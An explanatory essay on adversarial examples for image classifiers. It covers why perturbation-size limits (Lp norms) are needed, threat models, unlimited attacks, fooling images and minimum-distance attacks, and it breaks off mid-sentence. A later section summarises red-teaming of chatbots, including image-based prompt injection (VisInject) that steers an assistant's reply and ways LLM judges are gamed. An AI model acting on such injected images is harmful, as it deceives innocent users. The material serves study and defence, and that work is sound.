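# Why adversarial attacks on image classifiers need a limit on how much the image may change

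## Images, labels and what counts as an adversarial example

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what it shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier make a mistake. In the best-known cases, an attacker takes an ordinary photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes it so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier then labels it wrongly. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classes these as evasion attacks, which change the input to a trained classifier but not the classifier itself. Most researchers who study these attacks limit how much the attacker may change the picture, because a large enough change produces a picture of something else, for which a different label would be correct. Stating this limit exactly requires describing pictures as numbers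 and measuring the difference between two of them.

### Pictures as lists of numbers

A computer typically stores a grey picture as a grid of brightness values, one whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white) for each pixel. A colour picture needs three such values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Researchers often divide the values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016) report all their measurements on this scale in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The values, written in a fixed order, form a list x = (x₁, x₂, …) of length d.

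Three collections of labelled pictures come up often. *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits* holds 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. Each shows a single digit centred in a field of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so d = 784. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and ship. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel, so d = 3,072.

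ImageNet is far larger, with over 15 million pictures in roughly 22,000 categories. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled the pictures. The yearly contest built on ImageNet used about 1,000 of the categories. Because the pictures vary in size, the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* took a crop of 224 by 224 pixels from each. Each pixel has three colour values, so d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528.

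### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes the list x and returns one score per class. Its answer, written f(x), is the class with the highest score. In most of the neural networks discussed here, a final step called the softmax turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and people read them as probabilities. An MNIST classifier might score a picture 0.55 for "3" and 0.40 for "5", with the remaining 0.05 spread over the other eight digits, so its answer is "3". A change to the picture that shifts 0.08 from "3" to "5" makes the answer "5", even though the scores have barely changed.

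The loss is a number that measures the classifier's error on one picture. It is small when the correct class has nearly all of the score and large when the correct class has little. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to make the average loss over the training pictures small.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is a list of d numbers, one for each value in the picture. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that value goes up. An attacker who has the gradient therefore knows whether slightly brightening or darkening each value would increase the loss.

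### The true label

A classifier's answer is wrong if it differs from the correct label. For a picture in a test set, the data set gives that label, but an altered picture has no entry in any data set, so somebody has to decide what it shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, assume a labelling oracle O, an idealised judge that takes any list of d numbers and returns either one of the classes or the symbol ⊥, which means "none of the classes". For digits, the oracle amounts to careful people who look at the picture and either name a digit or reject it. The true label of a picture x is the oracle's answer, O(x).

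Many images need the extra answer, "none of the classes". Nearly all lists of 784 numbers between 0 and 1 look like television static, and no careful observer would call them a 3 or an 8. In CIFAR-10, even an ordinary photograph can fall outside every class. Krizhevsky's definitions put sedans and SUVs under "automobile" and only big trucks under "truck", and they exclude pickup trucks from both, so the true label of a photograph of a pickup truck is "none of the classes". A standard CIFAR-10 classifier doesn't have that option, so it assigns the photograph to one of its ten classes.

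No one has written a program that works as the oracle, which would have to be a perfect classifier. To find the true labels of altered digits, Tramèr and colleagues showed the images to a group of people and counted the true label as changed only if more than 70% of the group agreed on a new one.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

On the broad definition, an adversarial example is any input x* that an attacker creates so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*), meaning that the classifier's output differs from the oracle's. The definition doesn't require a starting image or limit the size of a change. A rotated photograph or a stop sign with stickers on it qualifies, and so does a new photograph taken from an odd angle, if someone made it to cause the mistake. Taken literally, the inequality also covers static, because the oracle outputs ⊥ (no class) and the classifier cannot. Tramèr and colleagues set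 a slightly weaker requirement for robustness, which is that a classifier should agree with the oracle on every input to which the oracle assigns a class.

The narrow definition is the one that most papers use. It begins with a starting image x that the classifier labels correctly, so that f(x) = O(x). The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of d changes, some positive and some negative, and submits x* = x + δ. The result counts as an adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

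- the answer changes, f(x*) ≠ f(x);
- the perturbation is small, meaning that its size ‖δ‖ is at most ε, a limit fixed in advance.

(Usage varies at the edges. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out, some papers drop the requirement that the classifier get the starting image right.)

The narrow definition is attractive because neither of its conditions uses the oracle O. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the broad definition proved difficult to work with because it relies on O, which in practice means asking people about every altered picture. A computer can check the two narrow conditions by itself, millions of times if necessary. But the narrow definition relies on the unstated assumption that every perturbation within the limit leaves the true label unchanged, so O(x*) = O(x). If that assumption holds, a changed answer must be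 a mistake, and everything that meets the narrow definition also meets the broad one. Otherwise, a classifier could fail the test by correctly changing its answer when the perturbation had turned the picture into one of something else.

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, compare two ways to get a stop sign classified as a yield sign. An attacker could paint a yield symbol onto the stop sign, but a classifier should label the result a yield sign, so we learn nothing about machine learning from this kind of attack. The attacker could instead add a small, precise perturbation to a photograph of the stop sign. The altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person, but a particular network classifies it as a yield sign.

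### Threat models

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of any claim that a classifier is robust, because they hold that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. A claim of robustness without a threat model tends to be either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

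An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer beforehand, for instance that a stop sign should be classified as "yield". Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, but the reverse does not hold when there are more than two classes. The choice of target considerably affects the reported difficulty, so Carlini and Wagner measure it for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class to reach, and the hardest.

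Attackers differ in how much they know about the classifier. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and typically can only submit pictures and see the output, which may be the full list of scores or just the final answer. NIST also recognises gray-box cases between these two, such as an attacker who knows the design of the network but not its parameter values.

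Attackers can fool a classifier with only black-box access. NIST's survey reports that recent techniques succeed with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. An attacker can also train a substitute classifier, attack it with full knowledge, and use the altered images against the real target. Evaluations still mostly assume white-box access, because a classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less. Success against a black-box attacker doesn't show that a classifier would withstand a better informed one.

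In the narrow definition, the condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε specifies what the attacker may do. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) define a threat model more generally as a function t that takes the starting image x and returns the set t(x) of all pictures the attacker may submit in its place. A limit on distance is one way to define that set. The attacker must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, or the result would not be a picture.

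### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Nearly all papers measure size with an Lp norm. For a number p of at least 1, the norm of a perturbation δ = (δ₁, δ₂, …) is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where the sum runs over all d values. Larger choices of p give more weight to the biggest individual changes. Four versions matter here, and a picture of only four pixels is enough to show how they differ. Suppose the attacker darkens the first and third pixels by 0.05 and brightens the second and fourth by the same amount, so that δ = (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05, +0.05).

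- L0 is the number of values that change at all, ‖δ‖₀ = the number of i with δᵢ ≠ 0. Here it is 4.
- L1 is the sum of the changes without their signs, ‖δ‖₁ = Σᵢ |δᵢ|. Here it is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²). Here it is √(4 × 0.0025) = √0.01 = 0.1.
- L∞ is the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|. Here it is 0.05.

L∞ is the limit of the general formula as p goes to infinity. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change should double the size but leaves the count the same, though people still call it one.

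A perturbation that changes only one pixel, (+0.1, 0, 0, 0), also has an L2 length of 0.1. But its L0 size is 1 instead of 4, its L1 size is 0.1 instead of 0.2, and its L∞ size is 0.1 instead of 0.05. An L∞ limit of 0.05 therefore permits the spread-out perturbation and forbids the concentrated one, an L0 limit of 1 does the opposite, and an L2 limit of 0.1 permits both. The choice of norm thus affects which changes the attacker can make. Carlini and Wagner use L0, L2 and L∞ because earlier work had used them, and they decline to say which is closest to human perception.

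Papers use different conventions for the size of a change, which can confuse readers who compare them. Some scale pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 on the first scale equals 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. Definitions of L0 for colour images also differ. The software package *Foolbox* (2017) counts changed values, while Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels, so changing all three colour values of one pixel has size 3 in Foolbox and size 1 by Carlini and Wagner's count.

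Limits in different norms do convert into one another, though only as bounds. If no value changes by more than ε, then each δᵢ² is at most ε², the sum of all d squares is at most dε², and so

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√d.

The attacker reaches this bound by changing every value by the full ε. This is possible from any starting image if ε is at most 0.5, because a value that can't go up by ε can go down by ε. Jordan and colleagues give 8/255 as the typical L∞ limit for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. With d = 3,072, the CIFAR-10 limit allows an L2 length of up to 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The MNIST limit allows 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a limit of 8/255 would allow about 12.2, roughly seven times the CIFAR-10 figure, although each value can still change by at most 8/255.

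An L2 limit large enough to allow everything an L∞ limit allows also permits much larger changes to individual pixels. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ limit of 8/255 keeps each value from changing by more than about 3% of its range. The smallest L2 limit that covers all of those changes is about 1.74. That limit would also let an attacker turn one black pixel completely white, since this changes three color values from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of √3, or about 1.73.

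### The observation of 2013

Attackers had misled simpler classifiers before anyone tried it on modern image networks. According to NIST's history, researchers showed in 2004 that a sender could craft messages to get past a spam filter that used a linear classifier. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-authors used numerical optimisation to search for small perturbations to images that would change a deep neural network's answer, and they found them reliably. Battista Biggio's group independently arrived at a similar method.

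According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the altered pictures in some data sets, including ImageNet, were so close to the originals that the human eye could not tell them apart. Other classifiers, including ones with a different design and ones trained on different portions of the data, often misclassified the same altered picture, so the mistake is hard to attribute to an accident of one network's training.

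Adversarial examples surprised people because the networks they fooled classified new photographs with high accuracy. People expected a network that could recognise pandas in new photographs to keep recognising them after a change too small to see, since such a change cannot turn a panda into another animal. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* concludes that classifiers with excellent test results are still not learning the underlying concepts that determine the correct label. That is a fairly strong interpretation, but the basic effect has held up. Carlini and Wagner later made a well-known ImageNet network misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of the stored values, a change of at most 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. As of 2025, NIST still described defence against such attacks as needing further research.

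An adversarial example is surprising only if the altered picture looks like the original. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes in its opening lines that a different answer for the altered picture may sound trivial if the two pictures do not look alike.

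## Why an attacker who can set every pixel can always change the answer

An attacker who can change a correctly classified photograph of a cat without limit can set every pixel to its value in a photograph of a dog. The perturbation δ is then the difference between the two photographs, and x + δ is the photograph of the dog. The classifier correctly answers "dog", but the usual scoring rule counts the attack as a success because the recorded label is still "cat". Jordan and colleagues treat the point as obvious, writing that without strict constraints the adversary may replace the given image with any image. The argument is worth spelling out because researchers usually give up a different premise from the one that causes the problem.

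### The argument

Let X be the set of all images of the size the classifier accepts, that is, all lists of d numbers between 0 and 1. The argument has three premises.

1. An attack on a starting image x succeeds if the classifier's answer to the submitted image x* differs from the starting image's label, f(x*) ≠ O(x).
2. The attacker may submit any image in X.
3. The classifier gives at least two different answers over X, so there are images a and b with f(a) ≠ f(b).

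For any starting image x, at most one of f(a) and f(b) can equal O(x), because they differ. The attacker can therefore always submit one that the classifier does not label O(x). Since this attack succeeds on every starting image, robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right whatever the attacker is allowed to submit, is zero. The attacker needs no gradient or knowledge of the network. The same two stored images are enough for the entire test set, and an attacker who doesn't know which to use can try both.

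Even a perfect classifier, one that agrees with the oracle on every image, has a robust accuracy of zero against an unlimited attacker. A person would also score zero, because when shown the dog in place of the cat they would say "dog", and the rule counts that as being fooled. Only a classifier that breaks premise 3, by giving every image the same answer, avoids this. A program that calls every MNIST picture a "3" is right on about a tenth of the test set, and no attacker can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is also about a tenth, higher than the perfect classifier's.

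A targeted attack requires a slightly stronger third premise, that the classifier gives the chosen wrong answer for at least one image. Any classifier that correctly labels at least one test image of each class satisfies this premise.

Without a limit on the change, success rates can't rank attacks or defences. Every attack that uses this freedom succeeds 100% of the time, and every useful classifier has 0% accuracy under attack, with or without a defence. Jordan and colleagues write an attack as a search through the allowed set t(x) for the image with the greatest loss. If t(x) is all of X, the set of possible images, the search depends on the starting image x only through its label, so the worst image for one cat is the worst image for all cats. On MNIST, ten images, one per digit, would be enough for ten thousand attacks. Such a search can't measure how the classifier behaves around x.

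Researchers on both sides of later disputes accept that the attacker must be limited in some way. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) severely criticise the usual size limits, but they also require a useful threat model to be non-trivial, meaning that no attack or defence should be both practical and always successful. Carlini and colleagues point out in their 2019 guide to evaluation that an attacker with no constraints could go beyond swapping pictures and flip bits in the network's parameters or corrupt the software that feeds it. No classifier can defend against all of these attacks, so a defence has to assume a more limited attacker.

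One of the premises must be dropped. Dropping the third would mean giving up on useful classifiers. Nearly all of the literature drops the second by limiting how much the image may change. But the first is the odd one, because it makes a correct answer count as a failure.

### Three meanings of success

Most papers use Premise 1 to measure an attack's success. Gilmer and colleagues give the standard measure as the fraction of test images for which f(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the label of the starting image. Jordan and colleagues compare the classifier's answers before and after the attack, which is equivalent if the first answer was right. The rule is easy to apply, but if the attacker turns a picture of something else into a picture of a dog, it counts the correct answer "dog" as an error.

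The obvious fix is to compare the classifier's answer with the true label of the image the attacker submits, so that an attack succeeds when f(x*) ≠ O(x*). This is the broad definition from the previous section with an unlimited attacker. Swapping in the dog no longer works, but only a perfect classifier is safe, because the attacker needs just one known mistake. A classifier that is right on 99.9% of 10,000 test images still gets ten wrong. The attacker can find those ten by checking the classifier's answers against the data set's labels, then submit any of them in place of every starting image. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists this among the ways security differs from ordinary testing, since a real attacker can look for one input that causes a mistake and send it every time.

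Tramèr and colleagues encountered the same problem when studying the reverse failure, in which the image's true class changes but the classifier's answer does not. They deliberately consider only changes of limited size, because otherwise an attacker could use a "trivial" attack, replacing an image of an 8 with any ordinary image of another digit that the classifier already mistakes for an 8.

So the repaired rule distinguishes a perfect classifier from an imperfect one, but it gives every imperfect classifier a robust accuracy of zero, whether its error rate is 0.1% or 40%. Reducing the error rate further doesn't help much either. Gilmer and colleagues cite their earlier result on an artificial high-dimensional data set, where an attacker could reliably find errors even though the classifier's test error was below one in a hundred million.

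When people say that an attack fooled a classifier, they mean something closer to a third rule, under which the picture still shows a cat but the classifier calls it something else: f(x*) ≠ O(x*) and O(x*) = O(x). This rule also relies on human labellers. A search that tried a hundred candidates for each of 10,000 test images would produce a million pictures to label, and attacking a different classifier would require labelling another million.

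Even this third rule, that the true label must stay the same, doesn't by itself stop an attacker from resubmitting a known mistake. If the attacker may submit any image of a cat, one misclassified cat can replace every cat in the test set, and a classifier with one known mistake in each class can be made to fail on every image. The rule leaves out a requirement people take for granted, that the submitted image should be a version of the starting image and not just another image from the same class.

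| An attack succeeds if | In symbols | What the unlimited attacker needs | Can a perfect classifier lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the answer differs from the starting image's label | f(x*) ≠ O(x) | any image with a different answer | yes, on every image |
| the answer differs from the submitted image's own true label | f(x*) ≠ O(x*) | one known mistake | no |
| the answer is wrong and the true label is unchanged | f(x*) ≠ O(x*) and O(x*) = O(x) | one known mistake in each class | no |

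### The size limit as a cheap substitute for a human judge

A limit on size deals with both problems if every perturbation within the limit keeps the true label, as the narrow definition assumes. All three rules then pick out the same attacks, so a researcher can apply the first by computer and get the same result as the third. The limit also requires the submitted image to be close to the starting image, so an attacker can't substitute a misclassified cat from elsewhere in the test set.

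Gilmer and colleagues use the term "label propagation" for giving every image close to a labelled one the same label, so that those images can be used for testing even though nobody has looked at them. They trace the idea to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which proposed measuring the error rate within a fixed distance, on the assumption that smaller changes should never alter the class.

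Goodfellow, an author of that paper, later explained the limit's purpose more fully. An attacker in the real world can usually send a classifier any input, so ideally one would test it on all inputs. Human labellers are too slow and expensive for that, so one tests on points whose labels are known without them. So ε should be as large as possible while the class stays the same, because a larger ε covers more of the inputs that matter. He calls it a common misconception that the perturbation has to be small so that people can't see it.

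This rationale differs from the one in most introductions to the subject, and it leads to a different choice of ε. If the aim is to keep changes invisible, ε should stop at the smallest change an observer would notice, whereas carrying the original label over to the changed image allows visible changes, and ε should be set just below the point where the picture could become something else. The usual MNIST limit of 0.3 in L∞ only makes sense for the second aim, since shifting pixels by almost a third of their range leaves plainly visible marks.

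Goodfellow compares norms using distances between real MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. In L∞, the closest two digits of different classes that he found were a 4 and a 9 at a distance of 0.76, well outside the limit of 0.3. In L2, the closest pair was again a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. He then added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4. The result still looks like a 4, but its L2 distance from the original is 4.8. An L2 limit wide enough to allow the noisy 4 would therefore also allow a 9 around at least one 4 in the data set, and that 9 would be wrongly labelled as a 4. L0 and L1 fail on this example too, though Goodfellow thinks they may do better on others, and he mainly wants to discourage the use of L2. The 0.76 distance applies only to digits in the data set, and an attacker can draw a new 9 that might be closer to a 4.

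Label propagation also reaches very little of X. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, each of the 784 values in an MNIST picture can range over at most 0.6 of the scale, so the images within the limit fill at most 0.6^784 of X, or about 10^−174. The regions around all 70,000 digits in the data set together cover less than one part in 10^169. Most images outside these regions are static, which nobody needs to classify, so this fraction exaggerates the gap in coverage. But they also include digits written with a thicker pen or shifted a few pixels to the left, which an attacker can use.

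Goodfellow calls the exercise a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard. He hoped that a defence good enough to win it would also do well on inputs that nobody can label easily. By 2018 he considered the outcome disappointing. The best defences were trained directly for the score inside the limit, and their gains didn't carry over to inputs outside it.

### Attacks that change nothing

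A size limit can prevent an attacker from replacing a cat with a dog, but it always allows the attacker to leave the image unchanged, because the perturbation δ = 0 has size zero in every norm. Sometimes the classifier already gets the unchanged image wrong, so an attacker can submit it as it is and hope for an error. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Its success rate is the classifier's ordinary error rate. Every defence they surveyed reported some errors on unaltered test images, so all of them are vulnerable to it.

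Robust accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy, because the allowed perturbations include δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged. An image that the classifier already gets wrong therefore counts as a successful attack without any change. The narrow definition of an adversarial example excludes this case, because it only covers starting images that the classifier gets right.

Goodfellow uses the same name for the stronger attack from the previous pages, in which the attacker finds a mistake and keeps sending it. A size limit stops this attack only if someone else chooses the starting image. In a benchmark, the starting images come from the test set, but elsewhere attackers often supply their own. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from "Not Hotdog", a phone app that sorts pictures into hot dogs and everything else. Its users had posted pictures on Twitter that fooled it.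 Some were jokes, such as a dachshund in a hot dog costume, and others were ordinary, such as a granola bar and a traffic cone. These people had no access to the network and presumably no expertise in machine learning. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading image-tagging system of the time tagged it only as "material". His family could tell that it was a fruit, and guessed apple. He counts the photograph as an adversarial example because he went looking for a setting that would fool the system.

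The test set attack matters for judging defences because many of them raise the error rate on unaltered images, which makes the classifier more vulnerable to an attacker who alters nothing. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a rise in test error should count as a loss of security. Goodfellow, a co-author, dissents in the same paper. He thinks the number of errors is usually irrelevant to security, which depends on whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them, and transfer them from one network to another.

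Both papers reproduce a calculation of how common attacks must be for a defence to be worth using. For one published ImageNet defence, the accuracy lost on ordinary images is worthwhile only if at least about 7.1% of inputs come from an attacker who keeps to the assumed size limit. A second defence in the same comparison was not the best choice at any share of attacks. The calculation needs an estimate of how often attackers turn up and what they do, which no benchmark can provide. Goodfellow, who dissents, seems right that a thousand scattered errors that no attacker can predict may do less harm than one that an attacker can use every time.

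### Confident answers for meaningless images

An unlimited attacker can also use images from outside the data set. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network would assign to a class with near certainty, using no starting image and no limit on distance. They tested two trained networks. LeNet misclassified 0.94% of the MNIST test digits, and a version of AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, gave a wrong first answer 42.6% of the time.

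Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps the best image found so far for each class, alters one of them at random, runs the network on the result, and replaces the stored image for any class in which the new one scores higher. They encoded pictures in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value mutates separately, which tends to produce static. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes the colour of each pixel from its position, which produces stripes, symmetries and repeated shapes. People had already used the indirect encoding to breed recognisable pictures on a public website, so the search could in principle have produced a recognisable starfish, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped it would.

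On MNIST, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images for each digit that looked nothing like handwriting but that LeNet labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. The search was less successful on ImageNet. Directly encoded images reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although for 45 of the 1,000 classes the search found static that scored 99% or more. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as the network's confidence on natural photographs. A third method, which followed the gradient upwards from a nearly blank image, also reached 99.99%, with mostly unrecognisable results.

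Retraining a network on fooling images does not reliably teach it to reject them. Nguyen and colleagues added an extra class for these images, retrained the network, and searched again. On MNIST, 15 rounds made no difference. The search still found images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence, although fooling images made up a quarter of the training set by then. On ImageNet, a single round lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Some of that improvement came from learning the style of the images rather than their lack of content, because the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website into the fooling class.

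The original versions of these networks couldn't answer "none of the classes", so they were bound to give static a wrong label. The important finding is that they did so with high confidence. If LeNet had given each digit a score of 10%, its answer would still have differed from the oracle's, but the result would have been unremarkable. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a network trained only to tell classes apart divides the whole of X among them, so the region belonging to a class extends far beyond any picture of it, and points deep inside the region get high scores whatever they look like. "Meaningless" is slightly too strong for some of the images. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and people could often see the connection once they knew the label.

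The unlimited attack was informative here because Nguyen and colleagues didn't use premise 1 and had no starting label to compare with. They tested whether a network would be nearly certain about a picture in which people see nothing, and a good classifier could have passed that test. As usual with unlimited attacks, somebody had to look at the pictures.

### Attackers who only care about the output

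Premise 1 fails in a different way when the attacker wants a particular output and doesn't mind what picture produces it. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition. The thief may hold up anything to the camera. There is no starting image, and the phone should stay locked whatever the thief presents. The attack succeeds if the output is in a set B of forbidden outputs, f(x*) ∈ B, so the condition no longer includes the label O(x). A phone that works perfectly never unlocks for the thief, so an unlimited attack that opens one reveals a real fault. The thief faces practical obstacles, such as having to build whatever the camera is to see, but none of them involves staying close to a given picture.

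A useful check on any unlimited attack is whether it would also succeed against a perfect classifier. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of knocking over a stop sign to make self-driving cars run through a junction. This works in any weather and requires no knowledge of machine learning, and the classifier is right to report no standing stop sign. The classifier has no fault to correct, although the danger is real and the car's makers have to deal with it.

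Chatbots that accept pictures are more like the phone. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks against language models, explains the difference by what counts as a violation. For a classifier, the right answer depends on the input, so replacing a cat with a dog is "not an interesting attack", and researchers settled on limiting the distance from the starting image, as measured by a norm. A chatbot's makers never want it to produce certain outputs, such as instructions for building a bomb, so any input that produces them shows that the safeguards failed, however far it is from an ordinary picture.

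In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, an early study of this kind, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked language models trained to avoid harmful output. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained a word from a list of toxic words. They allowed any input the attacker could supply, noting that a malicious user has no need to be stealthy. The text attacks of the time mostly failed against the model with safety training, but they also failed in test cases where a successful input was known to exist, so their failure was poor evidence of safety. Altered images succeeded easily against the open models that accepted images. Those models are now several generations old, and the study is useful today mainly for how it measured success. Judging the output removes the need for label propagation, because a computer can check a reply for forbidden words without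 knowing what the picture shows.

The check was crude, and Carlini and colleagues call their definition of toxicity extremely simplistic. It also brings back the replacement problem. Rando and colleagues point out that a user can ask a chatbot to repeat a harmful passage, which then appears in the output without revealing any new weakness. A user could do the same with a picture of the passage and a request to read it aloud. This attack would succeed against any system that can copy text, including a perfect transcriber. A criterion based only on the output is meaningful only if the attacker didn't supply the forbidden output in the input.

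The size limit is useful again when the attacker is a third party and the user is innocent, a setting in which Carlini and colleagues expected stricter constraints. In *VisInject* (2026), a user uploads a picture to an assistant and asks a harmless question, such as what it shows, while the attacker controls only the pixels. The altered picture must stay within an L∞ limit. One score measures whether the reply differs from the reply to the unaltered picture, and another measures whether the reply contains a phrase the attacker chose beforehand. The first score applies premise 1 to free text. It would be worthless without a limit, because the attacker could substitute any other picture and get a different description. The second score depends only on the output, but an attacker with no limit could satisfy it too, by writing the phrase across the picture in large letters and waiting for a user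 to ask what it says.

### What evaluation loses without a limit

Attacks on chatbots can be real findings even without a limit on the input, but Rando and colleagues argue that the missing limit has made it much harder to combine results from different papers. When everyone attacked image classifiers within the same ε, researchers could compare numbers between papers. Chatbots have no agreed set of allowed inputs. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the chatbot's model, which nobody would accept for an image classifier because the attacker could simply train it to give wrong answers.

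The worst case is also harder to find for chatbots than for image classifiers. Automated attacks that followed the gradient were better than people at finding it for image classifiers, but according to Rando and colleagues, people working by hand still do better than automated methods against chatbots. A chatbot's defender therefore can't treat the result of a standard attack as an estimate of the worst case.

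Testing attacks on chatbots also calls for a human judge, this time to decide whether a reply is harmful rather than what an altered picture shows. Researchers often give that job to another language model, and Rando and colleagues list the ways this goes wrong. Many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if its content is harmless. A defence whose output filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful replies that the judge misses.

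They also describe opposing views. One is that nothing has gone wrong, because everybody knew that size limits were a simplification and researchers are finally studying real attackers. Researchers could have defined a bounded version of the chatbot problem, for instance by capping the length of what the attacker adds, but mostly chose not to. Another view is that chatbots should be the easier case. A classifier has to recognize guacamole and also never label a cat as guacamole, whereas a chatbot only has to keep certain things out of its replies. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and combine the replies. This is a problem for the idea of judging by output alone, because no single reply then belongs to B.

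They recommend deciding what an attack is for. An unlimited attack with a loosely defined goal can be enough to warn people about a danger. For understanding the weakness and measuring progress against it, they want narrow, formal problems, such as attacking image classifiers under Lp limits, though they admit that a decade of work hasn't solved that problem either.

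## Searching for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer

When an attacker may submit any image, a changed answer shows nothing about the classifier, but the distance the attacker had to cover to get it can. A minimum-distance attack leaves the attacker free and uses the distance as the score. Given a starting image x that the classifier labels correctly, it searches for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

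- minimise ‖δ‖,
- subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),
- with every value xᵢ + δᵢ between 0 and 1.

In the targeted version, the second line becomes f(x + δ) = t, where t is the chosen wrong class.

Replacing the cat photograph with one of a dog is still allowed, but it requires a large change because two unrelated photographs differ in nearly every pixel. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) notes that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist but its perturbation need not be small. Replacement only gives an upper limit on the smallest change that alters the answer. The closest 4 and 9 that Goodfellow found in MNIST are 2.83 apart in L2, so if a classifier labels both correctly, the smallest change that alters its answer on either image is at most 2.83. Finding a much smaller change is informative, as when Carlini and Wagner changed an MNIST network's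 answers with perturbations averaging 1.36.

A perfect classifier now gets a sensible result instead of zero: its minimum distance at x is the distance to the nearest picture that people would label differently. But the program that calls every picture a "3" still does better, because no perturbation changes its answer and its minimum distance is therefore infinite. The minimum distance therefore means little without the ordinary error rate.

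### From the cost of editing spam to the length of a perturbation

Spam filter researchers posed this kind of problem nine years before anyone posed it for deep image networks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a spammer who edits a message to get it past a filter. Changing a feature of the message, such as the presence of a word, has a cost, and the total cost of an edited message is the sum of the costs of its changes. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of edits that makes the filter classify the message as innocent, which the paper calls the "minimum cost camouflage".

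Their model also includes what the spammer gains by getting through, and the spammer makes the edits only if they cost less than that gain. A spammer won't edit a message so much that it no longer helps sell the product. So the size of the change is limited here too, but by the attacker's own interests. Later work on images kept the minimisation but mostly left out the attacker's gain.

The filter in the model adds up a contribution from each feature and calls the message spam if the total passes a threshold. Each possible edit lowers the total by some amount, and the spammer needs the set of edits that lowers it far enough at the least cost. Choosing the edits that lower the total most per unit of cost doesn't always find that set. Suppose the total must fall by 10, and the spammer can make one edit that lowers it by 6 at a cost of 5, or either of two others that lower it by 5 at a cost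 of 4.5 each. The first edit lowers the total most per unit of cost, but the spammer then needs a second one, for a total cost of 9.5, whereas the other two together cost 9. Dalvi and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard by showing that it contains the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem about choosing what to pack in a bag. No known method solves every case of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Rounding the contributions to whole units allows a fast approximate solution, as precise as the spammer wants.

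A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* used a cost function that grows in proportion to the change, Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|, where xᵃ is the message the attacker would ideally send, x is the altered version, and aᵢ is the weight on a one-unit change to feature i. When every weight is 1, this is the L1 norm of the perturbation. Lowd and Meek also objected to the assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly, and had their attacker reverse-engineer it.

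Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the targeted problem for images with L2 length as the cost. The condition f(x + δ) = t is awkward for numerical methods, because an answer either changes or doesn't and so gives no hint of which way to go. They replaced it with a penalty and solved

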